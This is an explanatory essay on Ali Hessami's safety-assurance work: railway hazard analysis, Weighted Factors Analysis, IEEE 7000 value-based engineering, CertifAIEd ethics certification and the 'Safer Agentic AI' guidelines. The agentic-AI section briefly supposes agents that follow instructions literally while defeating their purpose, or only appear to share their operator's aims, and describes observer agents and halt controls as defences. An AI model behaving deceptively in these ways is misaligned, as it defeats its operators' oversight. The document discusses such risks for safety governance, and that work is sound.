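# Ali Hessami on ethics certification and safety assurance for autonomous systems

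## Hessami's career and his method of safety assurance

Ali Hessami is a systems safety engineer in London who became known for his work on railways and has worked since 2017 on standards for the ethics of artificial intelligence. He chaired the working group that developed IEEE 7000-2021, a standard for addressing ethical concerns during system design, and he designed the assessment process for CertifAIEd, a programme that certifies the ethics of AI products and services. Both come from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an engineering society with more than 400,000 members, and both borrow much from the methods engineers use to show that a railway is safe. The main question about his later career is whether these methods suit ethics.

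### Career

Hessami's background is in control systems, the equipment that runs industrial processes automatically, including those where a failure could kill someone. In the 1990s he led a national risk study at Railtrack, the company that then owned Britain's tracks and signals. He is now director of research, development and innovation at Vega Systems in London. He represents the UK on safety committees of CENELEC, which writes European electrical standards, and of its worldwide counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission. According to *Ali G. Hessami*, a biography from the publisher IntechOpen, he chairs the British subcommittee on machine learning, AI and cybersecurity standards for railways.

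Hessami has held overlapping IEEE roles that people sometimes confuse. According to IEEE.tv's *Ali Hessami*, he joined the IEEE 7000 project in 2017 as technical editor and later became its chair, staying until the standard was published in 2021. In November 2018, a date given in CPDP's *Ali Hessami*, a data protection conference biography, IEEE also made him Vice Chair and Process Architect of its Ethics Certification Programme for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, now called CertifAIEd. Some conference pages call him the programme's chair, but his own slides from July 2024, *Ethical Assurance of Technology through Standardisation & Certification* (Hessami, 2024), still use the title Vice Chair and Process Architect. IEEE defines an autonomous and intelligent system as a product or service that makes or recommends decisions by algorithm with little or no human intervention.

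### How engineers assure a railway

A standard is a published set of requirements or recommended practices that members of a standards body have agreed on. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Certification means checking a product, process or organisation against stated criteria and issuing a certificate if it meets them. Assurance, the wider aim, is justified confidence, based on analysis and evidence, that a system has the properties people want and lacks harmful ones.

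The remaining terms come from safety engineering. Hessami and Karcanias (2011), in *Complexity, Emergence and the Challenges of Assurance*, define a hazard as an object, state or condition that could lead to an accident if nothing detects or contains it. Risk is the expected value of a future loss, so it combines how likely an accident is with how bad it would be. By this definition, a hazard that kills ten people once in a thousand years carries the same risk as one that kills one person once a century. An emergent property is one that the whole system has but none of its parts has alone. Safety is the standard example. Two trains can collide because of how the brakes, signals and timetable interact, even if each works as designed.

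Hessami and Nicos Karcanias, a control theorist at City University in London, criticize the practice of learning about safety from past accidents. They point out that the same accident can have many different causes, that investigators often look for someone to blame instead of the underlying fault, and that new technology produces new kinds of accident. They call it "tantamount to negligence" to let accidents happen and then study them. They propose identifying hazards in advance, tracing each one back to its causes and forward to its possible consequences, and putting controls on both.

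In railways this search runs through a 12-phase life cycle, which *A Systems View of Railway Safety and Security* (Hessami, 2015) takes from the CENELEC standards. Engineers define the concept, then the detail and the operating context, and then analyse the risks. They write requirements, divide them among the parts of the system, and design, manufacture and integrate those parts. The system is then validated, accepted, operated and monitored, and finally decommissioned. Engineers open a hazard log in the first phase and keep it open through operation, so a hazard noticed in year ten goes into the same record as those the designers foresaw. Hessami criticises the standard scheme for starting requirements in phase four, which he calls "unreal and untrue", because customers, regulators and experience with older systems supply many of them before a project begins.

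The central number in the process is the tolerable hazard rate, which is how often a given hazard may occur before the risk becomes unacceptable. Under the CENELEC approach, the companies that run the trains and the track work with the safety regulator to identify the hazards and set these rates. Each supplier then works out its share. For example, if the operators decide that doors may open on the wrong side of a train no more than once in so many million hours of running, a door manufacturer works out which causes lie in its own equipment and designs to its share of that limit.

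Engineers gather the results in a safety case. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) describes an assurance case, the general form of this document, as a structured argument meant to communicate confidence that a system will be acceptably safe in its intended context. A safety case therefore has to explain why the evidence supports the claim, which test certificates alone do not do. Hessami has complained that the industry often forgets this. In the abstract of *Smart Safety Assessment, SSA* (2015), he writes that assessors broadly accept compliance with a rule or standard as adequate and so may miss other analysis and evidence, while the effort involved gives "a semblance of adequacy and completeness". The same problem can arise in a certification scheme, and Hessami was designing one three years later.

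### The 1996 risk study of Britain's railways

The best full-scale example of the method is the study Hessami and his team did at Railtrack. He dates it to 1996 and says it took three years. They aimed to find every way the national railway could harm passengers, workers, and neighbours (people who live near the line or cross it at level crossings).

The team held workshops for each group with participants from across the industry. They arranged photographs and drawings into "A Day in the Life of" a passenger, a worker or a neighbour. The passenger's day ran from entering the station, through waiting, boarding and travelling, to leaving the station at the other end. At each step the participants asked how things could depart from normal and expose the person to harm, a technique engineers call a hazard and operability study. They found 101 hazards for passengers, 119 for workers and 64 for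 neighbours, and several independent safety consultancies checked the lists.

A list of 284 hazards is hard to model, so the team grouped those with common causes into "core hazards". Hessami lists twenty for passengers, seventeen for workers and ten for neighbours. They range from the loss of safe separation between trains to mundane hazards such as the handling of heavy luggage, which took judgement to define. The team counted luggage handling as a hazard only where somebody had made an error, because otherwise the number of incidents would have been too high to be meaningful.

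For each core hazard they then modelled causes, consequences and losses. Hessami says this produced the first integrated risk model of a whole railway system and yielded tolerable hazard rates that suppliers could use. He also says it influenced the CENELEC report that now describes the shared approach to railway safety. He acknowledges that the study left out deliberate attacks.

The team drew its numbers partly from records and partly from expert judgement. For trains running into the buffers at the end of a line, for example, it took the causes from an incident database and Health and Safety Executive reports, but relied on expert judgement for the consequences. Hessami holds that each country needs its own study, because national culture heavily influences both the hazards and the requirements, and a country could be misled by adopting another's. If culture matters this much for hazards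 such as falling off a platform, it presumably matters even more for privacy or fairness.

A good risk model doesn't guarantee a safe railway. Railtrack collapsed after the Hatfield derailment of October 2000, and a court later found its successor, Network Rail, guilty of breaching health and safety law, as Engineering X's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield rail crash* recounts. The model included derailment as a core hazard, so the accident doesn't show that the model was wrong. Preventing the accident still required someone to find and replace the cracked rail.

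### Weighted Factors Analysis

Hessami's other main tool is Weighted Factors Analysis (WeFA), in which a group breaks a goal down into the things that help it and the things that hinder it. Hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong, so WeFA is easier to apply to goals like competence or, later, transparency.

Ivan Lucic's doctoral thesis, *Risk and Safety in Engineering Processes* (2010), gives the clearest short account of WeFA. Lucic, a London Underground safety engineer, had used the method on a strategic railway project. He thanks Hessami for his guidance, so he is not an outside critic. In his hypothetical example, a group first debates the aim until everyone accepts the wording, here "safe driving". The group then names the drivers, which in WeFA means factors that contribute to the aim. Lucic's are clear rules and procedures, and comprehensive driver training. Next the group names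 the inhibitors, the factors that work against the aim, in this case bad weather.

Each of these factors then becomes a small aim. In the expanded diagram, Lucic adds simulators, mentoring or coaching, and demanding timescales. The first two would presumably help training, and the last would hurt it. The group keeps splitting a branch until it feels that matters are clear enough and that another level would add nothing. It then weights the factors by how strongly each one influences the factor above it. There is no external test for when to stop or whether the group has missed something, so both depend on who takes part.

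Hessami's worked example is professional competence in safety roles. The top level of the model has six drivers, including knowledge, relevant experience and adaptability, and three inhibitors: too little new learning, too little practice, and repeated errors or violations. He regards this level as universal, while the levels below it vary with the job. A panel of experts writes those lower levels, sets the weights and gives each factor a measurement scale. Staff can then score themselves against up to five grades, from apprentice to leader, and see where they fall short.

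How the weights should combine into a score is less clear. Lucic wrote in 2010 that people had tried several techniques, including Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities) and fuzzy logic (which allows a statement to be partly true), but that no general mathematical theory of quantified WeFA was available. Anthony Hunter and Hessami had published *Formalization of Weighted Factors Analysis* in 2002, but it covers only a restricted version, Binary WeFA, in which every factor is either true or false. Their work gave a WeFA diagram a precise meaning and let users reason over it logically, as a set of weighted arguments for and against the aim. It does not cover the case an assessor usually faces, in which training is fairly good, the rules are mostly clear and someone wants a single overall score. An expert panel can still produce such a score, but it calculates the score by a convention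 it has chosen.

### Seven facets of performance

Hessami and Karcanias tried to fit all this into one general scheme. They hold that the behaviour of any complex system has seven facets: technical functionality, cost, environmental behaviour and sustainability, reliability (with availability and ease of maintenance), safety and security, quality, and perceived value. All seven are emergent, and they conflict with one another. Governments regulate safety and, increasingly, security and environmental performance, and leave the rest to companies and the market. The 2011 list does not include ethics, and the closest facet to it is perceived value.

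They propose two kinds of activity to assure these properties, assessment and management. Assessment finds out what could go wrong, in seven steps: identify the hazards, analyse their causes, their consequences and the resulting losses, compare the options for control, estimate the impact of those options, and demonstrate compliance. Management keeps the results under control for as long as the system runs. Its seven principles are proactivity, prevention, containment, preparedness, recovery, organisational learning and continual improvement. Building the system comes between the two, and they leave that to specialists in each field. They think assessment and management apply to almost any field, and this claim makes the later step to ethics look natural.

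Hessami and Karcanias also wanted analysts to draw a network of influencing factors for each management principle, quantify it, and merge the seven results into one System Integrity and Resilience Index. In the same paper, though, they call it "an open problem" to evaluate how far a system has the seven properties and how the properties affect each other. They add that where a system is very complex or very new, assurance comes mainly from the quality of the process and the competence of the people involved. This is a sensible fallback, but it means that in the hardest cases confidence rests much more on how people built the system than on what the system will do.

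### Can engineers assure ethics as they assure safety?

The title of Hessami's 2024 talk promises the "ethical assurance of technology". The reasoning that would get there from railways can be put as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a system behaves ethically is an emergent property of the system in its setting.
2. Engineers can assure an emergent property by managing the factors that drive or inhibit it.
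3. So engineers can assure ethical behaviour.

Porter and colleagues make a similar attempt, proposing to extend assurance cases from safety to the ethical acceptability of specific systems in well-defined contexts.

The claim that ethical behaviour is emergent is mostly right. The same scoring software can be harmless when a bank uses it to sort its post and unjust when the bank uses it to refuse loans, and nobody could tell which by inspecting the code. People, rules and setting all matter, as they do on a railway. There are exceptions, such as a company collecting medical records without consent, where the wrong lies in one identifiable decision and remains even if the system as a whole later behaves well. More importantly, knowing that ethical behaviour is emergent helps an engineer decide where to look, but she still needs a standard for judging whether the behaviour she finds is good.

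Managing the factors behind a property is harder to defend as a general method, even for safety. In *Closing the gaps*, a report on automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) find that using AI in an open environment leads to emergent complexity and then to uncertainty in the assurance process itself. Hessami and Karcanias faced a similar problem with sustainability. They treated it as a composite of simpler emergent properties, and said that measuring it would require identifying those properties, finding ways to evaluate each, and modelling how they combine. They considered this work beyond the scope of their paper. Ethics would need the same three pieces of work, and its components are more contentious.

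The main difference between the two fields is an assumption that the premises leave out. Railway engineers can assume that everyone agrees on the harm, as people at the Railtrack workshops did about falling under a train. Deaths can also be counted afterwards. Hessami quotes European figures for 2008 to 2010 of 0.156 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres by rail against 4.45 by car, and engineers can eventually use figures like these to discover that a railway's risk model is badly off. No comparable count exists for violations of dignity or autonomy, and people who agree that a system should be fair may disagree about whether a particular outcome was. It is also hard to say what a tolerable hazard rate for discrimination would be.

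In the competence example, Hessami says that having an expert panel set the weights in WeFA makes the scheme compatible with the values, preferences and perhaps cultural norms of the place where people will use it. That is an advantage for a signalling engineer's job description but a difficulty in ethics, where people dispute those values and preferences, and a panel that weights privacy above security takes a side in the dispute.

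A defender of Hessami could fairly reply that railway safety was never as objective as this contrast suggests. The buffer-stop model relied on expert judgement. Choosing a tolerable rate for any fatal hazard is a moral decision, and somebody at Railtrack or the regulator had to make it. Safety engineers have decades of practice in making such decisions openly and recording their reasons, and AI developers would benefit from doing the same. This seems right, and it supports a more modest conclusion than the one above. An organisation can use this method to show that it looked for ways its system might violate certain named values in a particular setting, and that it has controls for the risks it found. This is useful, but it does not show that the system is ethical, because the values come from outside the method.

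### *Safer Agentic AI*

Hessami has most recently applied the approach to agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals and take actions by themselves. He and Nell Watson, an engineer and AI ethics researcher, led a group of volunteer experts that circulated a first outline of guidelines, *Safer Agentic AI Foundations* (Hessami and Watson, 2024), on 22 May 2024. Their 336-page book for senior managers and technologists, *Safer Agentic AI* (Watson and Hessami, 2026), came out on 3 January 2026. Its five parts introduce AI agents and then cover the alignment problem (how to get a system to pursue the goals its makers intend), a toolkit for governance and safety, the effects on people and society, and the longer-term prospect of superintelligence.

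WeFA provides the structure for the framework that Watson and Hessami present on the project's website. The framework has nine drivers, which keep AI systems aligned and safe, and seven inhibitors, which push them towards unsafe behaviour. Of the nine focus areas the site names, six are familiar from other guidelines, namely goal alignment, value alignment, safe operations, transparency, security and responsible governance. The other three are contextual understanding, which is about keeping control across different operating conditions; "epistemic hygiene", which means keeping the system's information accurate; and "goal termination", which covers how an agent finishes a task and how its owner retires the agent.

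*A Blueprint for Safe Agentic AI Adoption*, an article on Kogan Page's site, condenses the group's work into ten recommendations. Several would look familiar to a railway engineer. Organisations should specify before deployment what an agent must never do, then test whether it could follow its instructions literally while defeating their purpose. They should give it only the permissions it needs, as they would a new contractor, start it on low-risk tasks, and be able to halt it or undo its actions at every stage. Requirements for human approval should become stricter as the risk rises. Other recommendations are specific to AI, such as watching for an agent that only appears to share its operator's aims, or assigning observer agents to monitor groups of other agents. The remaining recommendations are to build in self-checking, include ethicists in stress tests, teach users how to override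 the system, and help write standards.

Most of this is ordinary safety engineering, so it is easier to defend than the ethics work. Nobody disputes that an agent has done harm if it wipes a customer database. Value alignment is the exception, because it again raises the question of whose values to use. The ten recommendations are not weighted, so a manager who can afford only four has no guidance on which to choose. The article also states that "the practices are proven", but it reports no trial and no incident figures for organisations that adopted them.

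## IEEE 7000: how engineers turn values into design requirements

IEEE 7000-2021 sets out how an organization can identify the values that a planned system might support or harm, and turn them into design requirements. It applies to any product or service, with or without AI. Hessami chaired the group that wrote it, but its central method, value-based engineering, is mainly the work of Sarah Spiekermann, an information systems professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business.

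### From project to standard

IEEE approved the project on 30 June 2016 under the name P7000, according to the standard's page at IEEE (2021). Spiekermann co-initiated it and stayed as vice-chair until the end. In Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022), she recalls that the group started from her textbook and that she wrote the first draft in the summer of 2017. The textbook drew on value sensitive design, a research tradition from the 1990s on how to respect human values when designing technology. John Havens, who directed IEEE's wider initiative on AI ethics, also served as a chair of P7000 in its early days, according to Emerj's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Business Leaders*.

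The list of participants in the international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), shows that by the time the group finished, Hessami was its chair and Annette Reilly held his former job of technical editor. Hessami also led the subgroup on risk management and contributed to the parts on design and risk, according to IEEE UK and Ireland Section's *Former UK and Ireland Section Chair Launches First Generic Global Standard*. So the account of what values are and how to find them comes largely from Spiekermann, and Hessami helped shape what engineers do with the values afterwards.

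The group decided early that the standard should not be primarily about better AI or ethical algorithms, because that would have narrowed its mission. Over five years, 154 experts took part, 34 of them as members of the working group, and the members replied to more than a thousand comments. Of the 77 experts who voted, 93% approved. IEEE approved the seventh draft on 16 June 2021 and published it that September, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it in 2022. The vote shows that a self-selected group of volunteers could agree on a process, which is difficult in ethics, but it doesn't show whether the process works.

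### The process, with a telemedicine start-up as the example

The fullest published case concerns a start-up that planned to let patients talk by video to a general practitioner, who would then refer them to a specialist whom other doctors rated highly. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) describe how they took the company through the method while the standard was still a draft. Their later article, *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2022), explains the published version.

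The team begins with a concept of operations, a document that describes in broad terms what the system will do, who will use it, where its data will flow and which outside systems it will depend on. They should visit the place where the system will be used, if they can, and imagine the system at large scale. They also list the stakeholders. Direct stakeholders use or buy the system, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. The start-up named 20, including students who might want a sick note on exam day, elderly people without internet access, and young doctors who had not yet earned a reputation.

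Next the team elicits values, with help from a Value Lead, a specialist who knows both ethics and engineering and runs the exercise without being "the person in charge of ethics". Stakeholder representatives answer three questions based on ethical theories:

- What good and bad consequences would the system have if people used it at scale? (utilitarianism)
- What would it do to the character of the people it affects? (virtue ethics)
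- Which of the values at stake are so important that everyone should have to protect them? (duty ethics)

The standard also encourages a fourth question drawn from the local philosophical or spiritual tradition, though the start-up's team used only the three Western ones. The company's business plan had listed 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. The stakeholder exercise produced 214 possible harms and 253 possible benefits. The question about character produced the most original ideas. One was that doctors who rate their colleagues might become greedy or dishonest.

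A Value Lead then sorts this material into three categories. A core value is something people want for its own sake, such as privacy. A value quality is a form the core value takes in a particular setting, such as a patient's control over health data. A value disposition is a feature engineers build to support that quality, such as encryption. Sorting the 467 ideas took several days and yielded 14 core values. The researchers chose these mostly by counting how often stakeholders mentioned each one, but they warn that a count can miss an essential value that few people raise, and they tell the Value Lead to overrule the count when necessary.

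Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values. Under the standard, stakeholders should agree that the system is good for society, the organization should not use people merely as a means, and leaders should be able to take responsibility for the ranking. The ranking must also comply with law and human rights agreements. The researchers advised the start-up to put knowledge first, which would have made it a platform where doctors advise one another on difficult cases. The chief executive preferred equality, meaning equal access to good specialists regardless of money or insurance, which pointed to a lean help desk that passes patients on quickly. Leaders then sign a short public statement of the chosen values.

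Spiekermann and Winkler also believe that values have a natural order, an idea they take from the German philosopher Max Scheler. They rank respect between doctors above efficiency, because one can always ask what efficiency is good for. A patient who sees a kidney specialist in two days instead of two months might reasonably rank efficiency higher.

The third process turns each value quality into one or more ethical value requirements, which are organizational or technical requirements that serve a value people hold. Before writing them, the team checks the law and the philosophical literature for qualities that stakeholders missed. For example, the start-up's stakeholders described privacy in terms of control, security and anonymity, and European data protection law adds other qualities, such as the right to move one's data elsewhere. The requirements should be specific enough to test.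 One requirement for informed consent is that the information must be instantly accessible and comprehensible to laypeople.

One value quality for equality was that no biasing information should lead a doctor to take less care of a patient. The corresponding requirement is that the consultation must not expose an uninsured patient to such bias. To meet it, Spiekermann and Winkler suggest an interface that does not show doctors the patient's insurance status. Other requirements for equality needed no software. For example, the company had to find specialists who would treat poor patients at an affordable price, since a referral would otherwise be useless to those patients.

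In risk-based design, engineers ask what could stop the system from meeting each requirement, and choose a control for every realistic threat. This part of IEEE 7000 is the closest to Hessami's railway work, but it deals with threats to values instead of hazards. Where health, privacy or another critical value is at stake, the team also studies how much damage a failure would do and records the risk that remains. Many threats to social values are hard to quantify, so Spiekermann and Winkler accept a judgement that a threat is realistic or not, which would not be enough for a railway engineer who has to meet a tolerable hazard rate.

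Transparency management runs alongside the other four processes. Its main document is the Value Register, which links each core value by number to its qualities, requirements and controls. Spiekermann and Winkler want it to record who took part, where they disagreed and which executives signed off, so that nobody has to search for the responsible person after a scandal. The standard also has an annex on a "case for ethics", a name that recalls the railway safety case. Because the annex is informative, a team can conform to the standard without writing a case for ethics.

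The researchers presented their findings a year into the project, but the start-up's chief executive did not want to hear that ratings could breed distrust among doctors. He spent another year in talks with doctors' associations, which declined to cooperate, and finally gave up on ranking altogether. The exercise had identified a real problem early enough to have saved him that year, but it can't show whether the recommended design would have protected patients.

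### Why following the process guarantees no result

IEEE 7000 is a process standard. It specifies how people should work, whereas a performance standard specifies what the result must achieve. By contrast, the chairs of P7001, IEEE's project on transparency, told Emerj in an article produced in partnership with IEEE that they planned measurable levels of transparency, so that a company could claim its robot met level 4 for users and level 5 for certification engineers. A company that follows IEEE 7000 can claim that it consulted people, ranked their values and designed for those values, but it can't claim any particular level of fairness or privacy on that basis.

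The thresholds in the Value Register narrow this gap because a tester can check whether the system meets them. But each team sets its own thresholds, so two telemedicine companies could have very different consent screens and both conform.

Spiekermann has a good reason for preferring a process to a fixed list of principles. In an exercise she and Winkler describe, students studied a tracking system that would locate older customers inside a fashion shop. Students who had first read a list of ethical principles named privacy as the main issue. Those who visited the shop and talked to customers reported that customers wanted helpfulness, which was not on the list. But a customer who welcomes a shop assistant's help may not know what else the shop does with her location. To address this, the standard calls for checking the ranking of values against law and existing guidelines, which should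 move privacy back up.

### Where the process can fail

The process protects people only if three debatable assumptions hold: stakeholders can state the relevant values, engineers can turn those values into requirements without losing their meaning, and a system that meets the requirements protects the values.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary participants can name values when asked well. Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, compared the three ethical questions with product roadmapping, the usual way of planning features, for a food-delivery app, a smart teddy bear and a telemedicine system. Participants came up with more than three times as many value ideas using the ethical questions. The method's own developers ran the test, and they counted ideas without showing that these included the most important ones.

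A more serious problem is that the developer chooses whom to consult. A company that expects trouble from a patients' group can invite a friendlier one. *REConnect* (2025) raises the related objection that value-based requirements methods in general suit organizations whose stakeholders can be formally identified and scheduled, and miss informal community figures. Spiekermann and Winkler say that the team must include indirect stakeholders, should seek out critics and advocates for minorities, and must keep collecting feedback after launch. This is good advice, but the company being criticized has to carry it out. It is also unclear who was consulted in their own case. The 2020 article credits the values to stakeholder representatives, while Spiekermann and Winkler in 2022 credit innovation management students with finding 54 distinct harms and 63 distinct benefits for a Viennese telemedicine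 start-up. If both describe the same exercise, students may have been imagining what doctors and uninsured patients would say.

Translating values into requirements is hard even with the right people present. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, attribute this to values being ambiguous, plural and dependent on context. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026) cites a recent systematic review that found only two studies on how to get from abstract values to concrete requirements. Spiekermann addresses the problem with the vocabulary of core values and qualities, the numbered chain in the register, and a further check with the stakeholders. This works well for informed consent, where a tester can ask laypeople whether they understood the screen, but less well for respect between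 doctors. The chain shows which value a requirement came from, but not whether the requirement translates that value well.

A team can translate values into requirements well, follow every step of the standard, and still build a harmful system. Suppose a betting company consults its customers, ranks enjoyment first, writes requirements for fair odds and data security, and meets them all. Its app could still be addictive. The company picked its own stakeholders and makes money from the addiction, which could weaken the safeguards that the standard's defenders would point to: stakeholders have to agree the system is good for society, value-based engineering requires leaders to consider dropping a project on ethical grounds, and monitoring should catch harms nobody foresaw.

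Suppliers create another gap. Spiekermann and Winkler cite an estimate that less than 30% of today's software is custom-built. The telemedicine start-up, with a budget for five people, might have had no control over its video supplier's security. They suggest choosing partners who open their systems to inspection or building the component in-house, though a company of that size can seldom afford to build its own.

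They accept that it is hard to prove a system has achieved its value mission, since people perceive values differently, and they recommend collecting users' stories and experiences. They then argue that engineers can demonstrate an ethical system through their effort, with the register as "the objective proof of that intent". This argument is weak because good intent matters when a court or an employer assigns blame, but it doesn't help a patient whose diagnosis leaks.

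### Use and evaluation in 2025 and 2026

In *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025), Motnikar, Baum and colleagues, including Spiekermann, applied the standard's vocabulary to a chatbot already in use, a career-advice service that a European public employment agency had built on ChatGPT. From 16,908 sessions in February and March 2024, they selected 187 ethically sensitive conversations containing 593 chatbot outputs, and identified nine core values and 32 ways in which the outputs undermined them. The chatbot technically avoided discrimination by offering people diverse careers, but its recommendations subtly reinforced gender stereotypes, so it met a requirement without protecting the value behind it.

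The study shows that researchers can use the vocabulary to sort real failures, and can find problems in logs that a workshop might miss. It did not test the full process, because the researchers began with a finished product. They also divided the conversations among themselves and, on principle, did not measure how closely they agreed, so another team might not find the same nine values.

*Building the ethical AI framework of the future*, a comparison from March 2026, describes the IEEE 7000 series as highly developer-centric. It says the series covers data and training but only partly covers deployment and monitoring. This fits the stated scope of IEEE 7000, which is concept exploration and development. Spiekermann wrote in her Technology and Society article that the standard extends to later deployment "depending on its reading". Railway engineers, by contrast, keep the hazard log open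 for as long as the trains run.

Little has been published about companies that have taken a product through all five processes. Purdue University's *Value-based Engineering (VBE)* lists an organization promoting the method as a partner, which suggests interest more than use. The standard remains active, and IEEE lists no project to revise it. The best testimony from a user dates from 2021, when the chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform told Spiekermann in an interview that the method would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, and that he would "definitely use it again". Hessami called the approach "highly practical" when the standard came out. A year earlier, Spiekermann and Winkler had written that it was "not easily implementable in today's business context", since it needs time, new specialists and investors willing to wait. The small amount of published evidence of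 use since then fits Spiekermann and Winkler's view better than Hessami's.

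## IEEE CertifAIEd: how the ethics of a system is scored

CertifAIEd is Hessami's most direct attempt to inspect ethics the way an engineer inspects safety. An outside assessor checks a product against a list of ethical criteria and scores the evidence, then a separate outside certifier decides whether to issue a certificate. Under IEEE 7000, by contrast, a company judges its own work.

### From ECPAIS to CertifAIEd

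IEEE launched the programme in October 2018 as the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, or ECPAIS. Its chair was Meeri Haataja, who also led the ethics working group of Finland's national AI programme. Hessami became vice chair the next month. The founding members IEEE named at the launch included Accenture, the City of Vienna, Finland's Ministry of Finance and Vega Systems, where Hessami works.

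*Should we create a certification for AI ethics?*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes a debate under IEEE's auspices about whether anyone could or should certify AI ethics.

The programme went ahead with three suites of criteria, covering transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias. In March 2020, IEEE announced that they were complete and invited companies and governments to try them in particular industries (IEEE, 2020). Volunteers wrote a privacy suite in a later phase, but IEEE was already discussing privacy that October, in a webinar on criteria for the transparency, accountability and privacy of COVID contact tracing. IEEE later branded the programme CertifAIEd.

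Hessami's CPDP biography mentions six suites, but IEEE's programme page, updated in September 2026, names only four. The other two are governance and fairness, according to his 2024 slides. The governance suite exists at least in outline, since he lists eight drivers for it, such as aligned incentives and ongoing oversight, and five inhibitors, such as partisanship. Fairness appears only among the programme's objectives, without drivers or inhibitors, so it may never have become a suite of its own.

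### The four published properties

A group of volunteers wrote each suite, and Hessami was technical editor of all four. The accountability, bias and privacy groups each held 16 workshops to collect the factors that help or hinder the property it covered. The drivers differ between suites, except for three that appear in all of them: good governance in the organization, clarity about what the system does and where, and upkeep of the property over the system's life.

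| Property | Other drivers | Inhibitors |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Users know they are dealing with an AI; confidence in the system's behaviour; accessible control and feedback | Hiding the system's behaviour; fear of liability; protection of trade secrets |
| Accountability | Human oversight; informed users who can opt out or object | Random and systematic errors; rubber stamping; poor records |
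| Algorithmic bias | Fit with the setting; justified use of protected characteristics; monitoring | Lack of openness about the process |
| Privacy | Ethical design; human oversight; informed users; safe decommissioning | Excessive inference; pressure from authorities; accidental exposure; malicious exposure; random faults in learning systems |

IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* defines ethical transparency as "a contextual set of values pertaining to transparency", plus satisfying a framework of expectations about autonomy, self-determination and people's chosen communities and intimacies. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Privacy* has the same definition with "privacy" in place of "transparency". An assessor would learn little from either about what a transparent or private system looks like, so in practice the drivers and inhibitors have to serve as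 the definition.

IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability* defines ethical accountability as values and expectations about taking responsibility for actions, omissions and outcomes, and for their ethical consequences, such as justice and redress. IEEE leaves responsibility with people and organizations because it considers assigning any to the AI itself premature. "Rubber stamping" means doing the minimum to look compliant, and IEEE mentions "ethics washing" in this context.

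IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias* defines algorithmic bias as automated recommendations or predictions that disproportionately favour one party over another. Such bias can be harmful or beneficial. The specification defines *ethical* algorithmic bias as a set of values and expectations that limits the harmful kind to protect people's autonomy and freedoms.

The suite allows some intentional bias for two reasons. Sometimes a protected characteristic is relevant, as when male and female patients need different medical procedures. Other times a system needs the characteristic to avoid discrimination. For example, a lender that deletes applicants' sex from its data may still disadvantage women through its data on part-time work, and it can't check for this without knowing which applicants are women. IEEE also accepts that no system can avoid bias completely, since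 every input correlates at least slightly with some protected characteristic. A company that uses such characteristics has to document which ones it uses, why, what alternatives it explored, and what would happen without them. It also chooses and justifies its own threshold for unacceptable bias, so two lenders could both pass with quite different thresholds.

The privacy suite goes beyond legal compliance partly because privacy law differs between countries. The volunteers also wanted to cover things that legal definitions may miss, such as a person's "thought life" and the public identity of a group. AI makes this more pressing because it can draw conclusions from data that a company holds lawfully. A supermarket might lawfully keep a customer's receipts and work out from them that she is pregnant before she has told anyone. The suite requires organizations to keep telling people what their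 systems can infer, and to do market research to find out where the systems can do more than people expect.

### The resemblance to WeFA

The drivers and inhibitors appear to come from Weighted Factors Analysis (WeFA), Hessami's own method. This is a fairly safe inference, although IEEE doesn't name WeFA in the four specifications and refers only to an "adopted methodology" and a "model-based creative process". Both approaches use the same two terms, have experts build the diagram in workshops, and split each factor into more detailed ones. The specifications use two levels of factors for accountability and privacy, and up to three for transparency and bias. Nell Watson, who chaired the transparency group, later used WeFA openly with Hessami for their guidelines on agentic AI.

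Unlike WeFA factors, the published CertifAIEd criteria have no weights. CertifAIEd also treats each inhibitor as a requirement to meet, instead of counting it against the goal. For example, a company scores well on "protection of trade secrets" by showing that it doesn't use them as an excuse for secrecy. This makes the arithmetic easier, because a high score is always good.

### How an assessment works

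An assessment has four phases. In the enquiry, the assessor and the client agree on what to assess and describe how the system works in its setting. The next phase is risk profiling, which IEEE now calls "ethical profiling". According to IEEE, the assessor and the developers go through 26 values, including dignity, trust and fairness. For each value, they think of concrete scenarios in which the system might support or undermine it, and estimate how likely and severe the effects would be. This phase most resembles Hessami's railway hazard workshops, although it records benefits as well as harms.

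The risk profile determines which suites apply and sets one of three impact levels. Low-impact systems must meet the smallest set of requirements, and medium-impact systems a larger one. Systems likely to harm people's health, safety, security or welfare count as high-impact and must meet every requirement. IEEE can also adapt the general criteria to a sector or culture, which it calls profiling.

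According to *AI Ethics Certification*, an IEEE leaflet for prospective clients, the client and the assessor agree on which values the product affects and how much. A company that persuades its assessor to lower the impact rating from high to medium will face fewer requirements. On the railways, the safety regulator takes part in the equivalent decision.

The suites also apply their requirements at inconsistent impact levels. Every published transparency requirement applies even at low impact, while every published requirement under the drivers in the bias and accountability suites applies only at high impact. The transparency suite therefore requires a low-impact chatbot to let users opt out, but the same requirement in the accountability suite doesn't apply to it.

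The assessor works through ethical foundational requirements (EFRs), checking each one against evidence. An EFR is either mandatory or recommended. Of the 28 published for transparency, 26 are mandatory, and the two recommended ones concern simulating and modelling how the system will operate. Each EFR also lists its duty holders, the parties that must meet it. These can be the developer, the integrator who assembles the components, the operator, the maintainer or the regulator, but not end users.

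The privacy suite uses this division well. When a system is retired, for instance, the developer must have supplied shutdown instructions, and the operator and maintainer must ensure that the data is deleted. The transparency suite, however, assigns every requirement to all five parties, so on paper a regulator has the same duty as the operator to provide an opt-out. Responsibility is less clear here than in the railway industry, where a door manufacturer has a better idea of its own share of the risk.

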